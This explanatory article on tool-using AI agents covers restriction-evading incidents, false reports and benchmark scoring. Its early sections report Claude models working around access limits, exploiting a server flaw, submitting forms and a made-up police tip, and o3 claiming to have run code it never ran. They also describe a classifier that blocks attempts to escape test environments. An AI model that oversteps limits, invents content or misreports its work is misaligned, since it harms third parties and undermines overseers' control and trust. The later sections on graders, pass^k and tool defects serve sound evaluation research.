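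Anthropic has reported what happens when models handle this distinction badly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
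- It got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified, and considered them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the behaviours were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

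In the best-known case, which is less clear-cut, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, with a form for sending tips to the police. It submitted a tip that included "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

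Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) lists what the model's instructions forbade: logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. The instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, so the model broke no explicit rule about them, and it hadn't met an obstacle either. It had a text box to fill but no true information to enter, much like an agent with a missing argument, so it invented the content.

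A longer list of forbidden actions would have covered this form, but perhaps not the next unexpected case. A shorter instruction, "You may read pages and fill in forms, but never submit one", would cover every form on every site. Even better, the client could block submissions, since the model might misread either instruction.

Anthropic's response used both approaches. It is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely, and it has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches cases like these. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes an earlier safeguard, a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This can work even when the model doesn't recognise the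 prohibition, but only if the classifier detects the attempt.

Anthropic has monitored for this behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview, which it made available to selected organisations in April 2026. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests), gives the rate that the automated monitoring found. Claude circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs of the model). A long task can take a hundred completions, so if the rate were exactly 0.01% and the cases were independent, almost 1% of such tasks would contain at least one case. The figure includes only the cases that the monitoring caught.

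In the same notes, when researchers wrote the beginning of the model's output, Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of coding tests, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. These tests are deliberately harsh, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. But they suggest that a model that has already started to go wrong is much more likely to do harm than the monitoring figures imply, which is a good reason to put the check before the first risky call.

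### False reports

A model that doesn't stop may still fail, and then it has to describe the result. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In these tests the model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some and defended the claim when users questioned it. In one conversation it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. Transluce suggested this might be partly because the model's reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in its context, so it had no record to consult when a user asked how it had reached an answer.

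o3 is now several generations old, but the same kinds of false report still matter, and a client can check for them because it has a complete log of the calls:

| False report | Example | What the client can check |
|---|---|---|
| A call that the model never made | "I also checked the evening trains" | Whether the log contains that search |
| An invented result | A fare of €31 | Whether any result contains that fare |
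| Success after an error | "Your ticket is booked" | Whether `pay` returned an error |

The third check fails if the tool returned a success message for a payment that didn't go through. The first two are hard because a model can describe a call in many ways and can calculate a correct figure that doesn't appear in any result. A client therefore often needs a second model to compare the answer with the log.

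*ToolHACE* (2026) is a dataset for testing such checkers. The checker receives an answer that a model wrote after using tools, decides what kind of fault it has, if any, and marks the smallest piece of text that is wrong, such as an incorrect fare. Another category of fault covers unrequested sentences at the end of an answer, such as "I can also reserve a hotel in Turin" from an agent that has no hotel tool. The agent can't do what it offers, but the error is easy to overlook because the offer sounds polite.

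Answers that leave something out also have a category, but the checker marks no text for them because every word may be true. The agent that paid for a seat to Geneva and then switched to Chambéry reported the correct route and price. Only a comparison with the log would reveal the Geneva ticket, so it is useful for any final report to list every call that changed something.

Most false reports probably involve no intention to deceive. Most of Li's agents that caused a duplicate still reported that the task was complete, and many of them had received no sign that it wasn't. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000 completions. These findings are compatible because an agent can badly mislead a user by repeating a wrong result in good faith, or by guessing at a capability, as Replit's agent did when it said a rollback was impossible.

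### What persistence is worth

An agent needs to be persistent, or a temporary timeout would end the task and the agent would never find the route through Chambéry. Woo and colleagues' models mostly gave up too early after temporary failures. An agent that brought every error to its user would also save them little work.

Training discourages stopping when it rewards only the finished task. If success scores one point and everything else scores zero, the agent never gains by stopping and should use any route with some chance of success. Anthropic acknowledged a version of this in August 2026, when it wrote that cybersecurity evaluations create selection pressure towards persistence and working around obstacles. The whole task in such an evaluation is to get past a barrier, so a model can't easily learn from those tasks alone that most barriers elsewhere are there for a reason.

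A penalty for failed attempts would change the incentive. If a success earns one point, a failure loses k points and stopping scores zero, the agent should make an attempt only when its chance of success is above `k / (1 + k)`. With k = 3, it should stop unless it is more than 75% sure of success. The same trade-off applies to the choice between asking and guessing, and to missing values and doubtful answers.

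This rule doesn't suit prohibitions, because an agent that is 99% sure it can evade the employer's fare limit would still go ahead and earn its point. Training has to score a task completed by a forbidden route below an honest stop, however good the result. The grader also has to see the tool calls, because the final answer looks the same whether the agent bought the ticket within the limit or evaded it.

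Simply making models less persistent would lose much of the recovery that the rest of this work has achieved. A more careful method would be to train them on pairs of tasks that differ only in the reason for a failure. For example, if the train is full, the agent should look for another, but if the account owner has refused the fare, it should report that and wait. A model that always pressed on or always stopped would fail one task in each pair.

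## How tool-using agents are tested and what the scores mean

Training on such pairs and benchmarking both require a grader that can distinguish good runs from bad ones. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring them. A grader can examine the calls, the text of the run, the final world state, or the events along the way, and the result for the same run may differ depending on which it examines.

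### Four ways to score a run

Suppose a benchmark uses the booking from Lyon to Turin, with the added rule that the user must approve the price before the agent calls `pay`. The reference solution has three calls: a search, a hold on T517 and a payment. A grader could use any of these methods:

- Matching calls: software compares the agent's calls and arguments with the reference solution.
- Using a model as judge: a language model reads the trajectory, or only the final answer, and decides whether the agent succeeded.
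- Checking the final state: software looks at the bookings after the run for one ticket on T517 and one charge of €35.
- Checking events: software searches the log for events that any good solution must contain and for events that must not happen. It can also check their order, such as approval before payment.

In each of these runs, one method disagrees with the other three:

| Run | Matching calls | Model as judge | Final state | Events |
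|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent searches twice, then books correctly | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The agent reports a ticket but never called `pay` | Fail | Pass, if the judge reads only the answer | Fail | Fail |
| `pay` returns a success message but issues no ticket | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The agent pays before the user approves the price | Pass | Pass, if the judge overlooks the order | Pass | Fail |

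Matching works well for a single call, where a grader can list every acceptable value, but a long task can usually be completed correctly in several ways. A final-state check accepts all of them, but it relies on the task changing the state. If a user only asks which train to Turin is first, the bookings should stay the same, so the grader also has to check the agent's answer.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built *DynamicMCPBench* around events. Most of their tasks (88%) only read data, so a final-state check can't score them. To write a task, they had an agent pursue a goal on real MCP servers. A language model then turned each successful run into a list of required effects, forbidden actions and necessary orderings. Software checked the list against the run it came from and rejected about a quarter of the tasks because a required effect was missing.

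A required effect can be a call to any of several interchangeable tools, or a value that must appear in a tool's result. Only 15.5% of the required calls allow more than one tool, so for most of them the method is close to matching calls. The benchmark replays recorded results to give every model the same conditions. If an agent takes a route that the original run didn't take, it gets an error, even if the route would have worked on the live server.

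### What the main benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Main scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | Answers requests using public web APIs | Model as judge |
| Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard | Writes calls, in newer versions over several turns | Matching calls, plus the state of a simulator |
| ToolSandbox | Uses the functions of a simulated phone and talks to a simulated user | Required and forbidden events |
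| AppWorld | Writes code that operates simulated everyday apps | Final state |
| τ-bench and τ²-bench | Serves a simulated customer under a company's rules | Final state, plus required information in the reply |
| MCP-Universe | Works with real MCP servers in six areas | Software checks of the outcome |
| MCP-Atlas | Combines tools from real MCP servers to answer a question | Model as judge, one claim at a time |
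| Toolathlon | Completes long tasks across several programs | Final state |

Several of these benchmarks test problems from the earlier sections. In ToolSandbox, an agent can't send a message while mobile service is off, so it has to discover this precondition and meet it first. AppWorld checks for unwanted changes as well as the requested ones, and such a check would catch the useless ticket to Geneva. In the telecoms part of τ²-bench, the customer also has tools, and the agent has to guide them through part of the repair.

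*MCP-Atlas* (2026) contains 1,000 tasks written and verified by people, for 36 servers with 220 tools. The prompts don't name any server or tool, so the agent has to work out which ones it needs. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, says the grader divides the correct answer into separate factual claims, and a language model gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 points. Different sequences of calls can therefore earn full marks. An automated analysis attributed 63.3% of the diagnosed failures to the model's reasoning, not its tool calls. Some strong models made the right calls and then stopped too early or combined the results incorrectly.

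Where a commercial service would be hard to reset, Toolathlon uses a self-hosted open-source program, such as Poste.io in place of Gmail or WooCommerce in place of Shopify. Each run can then start with a realistic mailbox or shop.

### The problems with ToolBench and their repair

ToolBench, the collection behind the DFSDT results, had three weaknesses. Its web APIs were live, so the same agent could score differently if an API changed or disappeared between tests. Language models had written the requests from lists of tools, and the available tools couldn't fulfil some of those requests. Kamiński and colleagues point out that ToolBench's own creators reported flaws in a large share of the requests and trajectories. Finally, ChatGPT judged the results under rules that could pass a run in which the agent had given up.

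StableToolBench, from 2024, changed all three:

1. A virtual server stores the APIs' responses and returns the stored response when an agent repeats a call. If it has no stored response and the real API doesn't work, a language model imitates the API.
2. Several language models vote on whether each request is solvable, and the benchmark keeps only those that pass.
3. GPT-4 replaces ChatGPT as the judge.

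These repairs make scores easier to compare but create new problems. An imitated response only has to look plausible, so an agent may succeed with data that the real service would never return. The judge is stronger, but it is still a language model and can make mistakes. The virtual server also hides real outages, which makes the benchmark less suitable for testing recovery. A better way to test recovery is to keep the server stable and inject known faults, as the error-recovery studies did.

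### Scores of recent models

The best models have almost reached the maximum on some older benchmarks. On the telecoms part of τ²-bench, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%, though developers reported all 30 scores on that list themselves. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5 scored 44.5% when the benchmark launched, and Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 62.3%, according to Scale AI. By mid-2026, CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* listed Gemini 3.5 Flash at 83.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 83.3%. The original Toolathlon was harder, and the top score on LLM Stats' list for it was Claude Opus 4.8's 59.9%.

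OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement from September 2026, gives no scores for τ-bench, MCP-Atlas or Toolathlon. It does include AutomationBench, which OpenAI groups with professional work. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) adds results from November on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of business operations by the software company ServiceNow:

| Benchmark | Model | Score |
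|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% |
| AutomationBench | Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% |
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Claude Opus 5.5 | 35.8% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | GPT-6.2 Sol | 22.0% |

Newer versions of some of these models have since come out, so the best current scores are probably higher. Still, the table shows that strong models fail more than half the tasks on newer benchmarks. The gap of 13.8 points on EnterpriseOps-Gym is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-6.2 Sol cost about a seventh as much per task. Noeri sells specialised AI systems and published these results to show that its own system did better, at 50.4%.

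Scores also depend on how long a model reasons, which developers can usually set. Opus 5.5 scored 29.1% on EnterpriseOps-Gym at low effort and 35.8% at maximum effort, though a difference this size could be due to chance. OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort setting. This slightly favours models tested at more settings, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

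The test set-up can affect a score as much as the choice between two leading models. CodingFleet lists Opus 4.8 at 82.2% on MCP-Atlas in Anthropic's own set-up, and its figures imply about 77.8% for the same model in the set-up of Z.AI, another AI developer. That gap of about 4.4 points is far larger than the 0.3 points separating Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Fable 5, whose developers also used different set-ups.

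The effect was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, though it isn't a benchmark of tool use. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's client and 62.7% with the default one. OpenAI's client kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next and summarised long conversations. Using it also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

A model's score may include answers from another model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Fable 5 in which Anthropic's safeguards flagged some of the prompts. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts instead, and the software recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. Through the API, the same prompts produced a refusal, so testers had to choose between counting the refusal as a failure and letting Opus 4.8 try.

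### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most of these scores measure single attempts, but a company that lets an agent handle bookings every day needs it to succeed every time. τ-bench therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed. The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits tasks such as programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep one that works.

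If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimates for that task are:

`pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)`

`pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)`

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight trials, and 15 of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 15/70, or about 21%. Since only two trials failed, every choice of four contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. Other results out of eight give:

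| Successes in 8 trials | Single attempt | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.5% | 7% | 100% |
| 6 | 75% | 21% | 100% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 50% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In eight trials of one task, going from six successes to seven raises the pass^4 estimate from 21% to 50%, so the estimate for a single task is imprecise. Benchmarks average the estimates over many tasks. A simpler method would raise the observed success rate to the fourth power, which gives 32% for six successes (0.75^4). This overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky set of trials raises the fourth power more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

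The average also depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks. Of two agents that both succeed in 50% of single attempts, one that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others has a pass^3 of 50%, while one that solves every task half of the time has a pass^3 of only 12.5%.

Kamiński and colleagues used pass^3 to compare 24 models on 750 tasks. Scores ranged from 7% to 51%, and the strongest models scored 7 to 8 points higher on single attempts. If the best model had a 58% chance of solving each task, its pass^3 would be about 20%, not 51%. The models therefore seem to have solved most tasks either nearly always or hardly ever. Replay probably contributed, because the tools returned the same results each time.

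Average pass^3 across all the models fell from 39% on tasks that needed a chain of one or two calls to 13% on those that needed five or more. Thirty-one percent of the tasks weren't solved by any model, but some of those may be faulty, since 104 of the 750 tasks didn't fully reproduce the effects of their own reference solutions. Leaving out those 104 raised every model's score by about six points and didn't change the order of the models.

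### When the grader is wrong

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts read 496 runs from four benchmarks and decide for themselves whether each agent had succeeded. They disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases, or 18.5%:

| Benchmark | Runs reviewed | Disputed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 13.5% |
| Berkeley leaderboard, version 4 | 200 | 20.0% |
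| LiveMCPBench, another test on MCP servers | 95 | 30.5% |

In one τ²-bench task, a customer asked to cancel two flight reservations and wanted to know the total cost of the others. The agent made all the right calls and correctly gave the cost as $708. The grader failed it because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, a customer wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a person without processing the return, and passed because the grader counted an unchanged database as correct.

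The second case is a general weakness of final-state checks. If the expected final state is the same as the starting state, an agent that does nothing can pass. An earlier review found that the original τ-bench counted empty responses as successes.

Grading errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in an agent's score. Experts disputed almost 10% of the grader's verdicts in τ²-bench, finding that it had wrongly failed eight runs and wrongly passed three. Correcting these errors would raise the agent's score by only five tasks out of 112, or 4.5 percentage points.

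Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran the same model on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench 23 times. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. They varied at least as much as they would by chance if the model had a 69.4% probability (its average score) of passing each task, which would give a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Part of the variation came from the agent and part from the judge, a small model that wrote new criteria for each task on every run. The researchers didn't grade the same runs repeatedly, so they can't separate the two.

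The audit also has weaknesses, so its individual examples are stronger evidence than its exact rates. It took 89 hours of work, so if all three experts read every run, each spent less than four minutes per run. The paper also places the flight task in τ²-bench's retail section, so its labels may contain mistakes too. Vaghasiya and colleagues propose their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, as a better design. Its verdicts agreed with the experts' in 95.5% of cases, but on different tasks and models.

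Event-based scoring has a similar error rate. In a check of 750 runs by one model, people agreed with Kamiński and colleagues' grader 74% of the time. They agreed with about 95% of its passes, so most of its mistakes were runs it should have passed but failed.

### When the tool doesn't match its description

Even a perfect grader depends on tools that work as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the descriptions and code of 34 state-changing tools in four benchmarks and found defects in seven of the tools.

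τ²-bench has a tool called `refuel_data`, which adds mobile data to a phone line. According to its description, it checks that the line is active, but someone had disabled that check in the code. In a trial call, the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line and billed the customer $80. The researchers then built 1,120 runs that reached this defect. The grader passed every agent that added data to a suspended line, and failed the same runs when the tool worked as described. None of the benchmark's reference solutions reaches the defect, so its effect on published scores may be small.

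MedAgentBench, which simulates a patient record system, has a more serious defect. When an agent tries to change a record, the benchmark returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully" but changes nothing, and the grader checks only the request. The MedAgentBench paper discloses this simplification, but the agent isn't told. A careful agent that reread the record to confirm the change would find the old data, and might reasonably repeat the call or report a failure. The benchmark could therefore penalise agents for checking their changes, which protects against silent errors.

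In AgentDojo, a security benchmark, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change something don't match their descriptions. One reserves a rental car but leaves the end time out of the booking, even though its success message includes that time. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers' checking program missed most of the defects they planted to test it.

Bellibatlu and colleagues count a simplification in a simulated tool as a defect only if the agent can't read about it. Correcting the tool's description therefore fixes the defect as well as correcting its code would. This seems right for a test of how well agents use the information they have, though a benchmark with very crude tools may still be a poor guide to how agents perform in real work.

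### What a score leaves out

Suppose one agent books T517 without any mistakes. A second agent holds a seat on T533, notices that the train arrives too late, cancels the hold and then books T517. A third also holds T533 by mistake, never notices, and later books T517 for some other reason. These are the results under two methods, with "never hold a seat on a train that arrives after noon" as a forbidden event:

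| Agent | Final state | Forbidden events |
|---|---|---|
| Books T517 directly | Pass | Pass |
| Holds T533, cancels it, books T517 | Pass | Fail |
| Holds T533, leaves the hold, books T517 | Fail at once, pass after 15 minutes | Fail |

A final-state check gives the first and second agents the same score because it neither penalises the second agent's mistake nor gives it credit for detecting and undoing it. Checking for forbidden events doesn't measure recovery either. In Kamiński and colleagues' benchmark, a single forbidden action fails the whole task, so the second and third agents both fail.

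A benchmark could instead report separately how often an agent makes a wrong change, notices it, reverses it, and tells the user about any effect that remains. Tool-Veritas does part of this by recording first-attempt successes separately from successes that needed a repair. Ding and colleagues propose a protocol that scores agents with long-term memory on changes of state and the duty to recover from them, as well as on the quality of their answers. To compare agents fairly, a benchmark could also start every run just after the same mistake. Otherwise, the agents that make the fewest mistakes have the fewest chances to show recovery.

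Most benchmarks also use a single description for each tool. Kamiński and colleagues, for example, keep the descriptions that the servers' developers wrote, so that rewriting doesn't affect the agent's score. The fourth version of the Berkeley leaderboard varies the format of the function descriptions but not the information in them. A high score therefore shows that a model can use those tools with those descriptions, but not how much of its success is due to the descriptions. The experiments that did vary them suggest that the effect can be large.

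### A test that would separate the effects of description, model and client

To separate these effects, researchers would have to vary all three in every combination and keep everything else fixed:

1. Build a set of tools that no model has seen in training, and check that the code does what the descriptions say.
2. Write the tasks before the alternative descriptions, so that no description can borrow their wording.
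3. Write several descriptions of each tool.
4. Run every description with every model and every client, several times per task, with the same reasoning effort.
5. Add the same fault at the same point in a known share of the runs.
6. Score the final state, the events and the recovery separately.

The original description of `hold_seat` is "Reserve one seat for 15 minutes without payment. Returns a hold_id." Researchers could compare it with four others:

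| Version | Change | What a difference in success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fact removed | No mention of the 15 minutes | Whether models use the time limit |
| Reworded | "Holds a seat, unpaid, for a quarter of an hour and gives you a hold_id." | Whether wording matters when the facts stay the same |
| Padded | The original plus an irrelevant sentence | Whether length alone has an effect |
| False | "60 minutes" instead of 15 | Whether models believe the description or the tool's results |

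The padded version controls for length. Without it, a difference in results could come from either the fact that a rewrite adds or the extra length.

Researchers need every combination because the effects may depend on one another. Suppose two models achieved these success rates, which are invented:

| | Original description | Better description |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 70% |
| Model B | 70% | 74% |

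The better description adds 20 points for model A but only 4 for model B, so the average gain of 12 points is far from the gain for either model. An experiment with only model A would greatly overstate what model B's users could gain.

Existing studies provide parts of this design. Lu and colleagues changed one field of the documentation at a time and found that replacing a single ReAct agent with a team of agents reversed the effect of several fields, including the description of what the tool does. But they made that comparison only with GPT-4o, and compared models only with the ReAct agent, so they couldn't see how all three factors combine. Hasan and colleagues wrote a router that swaps a tool's description while the agent is running and leaves the server's code untouched, as step 4 requires. Felendler and colleagues varied the client, but used only two tasks for each of their ten servers.

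With five descriptions, four models, three clients, 100 tasks and four attempts at each task, the test would need 24,000 runs. Noeri paid about 9 cents per task for Opus 5.5 at high effort on EnterpriseOps-Gym, and at that price the test would cost about $2,200. If about half of the runs succeed, the test needs about 580 independent runs of each description for a gain of 5.85 points, the median in Hasan and colleagues' study, to be twice its standard error. Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent, so adding tasks is better than adding attempts.

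Researchers can't always vary the model and the client separately. Developers train their models on particular tool formats, so a model may do better with its own developer's client. Clients also differ in what they do after a failure. The one used with MCP-Bench, the source of Felendler and colleagues' tasks, has its own retry logic, which could make a model seem better at recovering from errors than it is. The test should include at least one plain client that none of the models' developers wrote, with automatic retries switched off.
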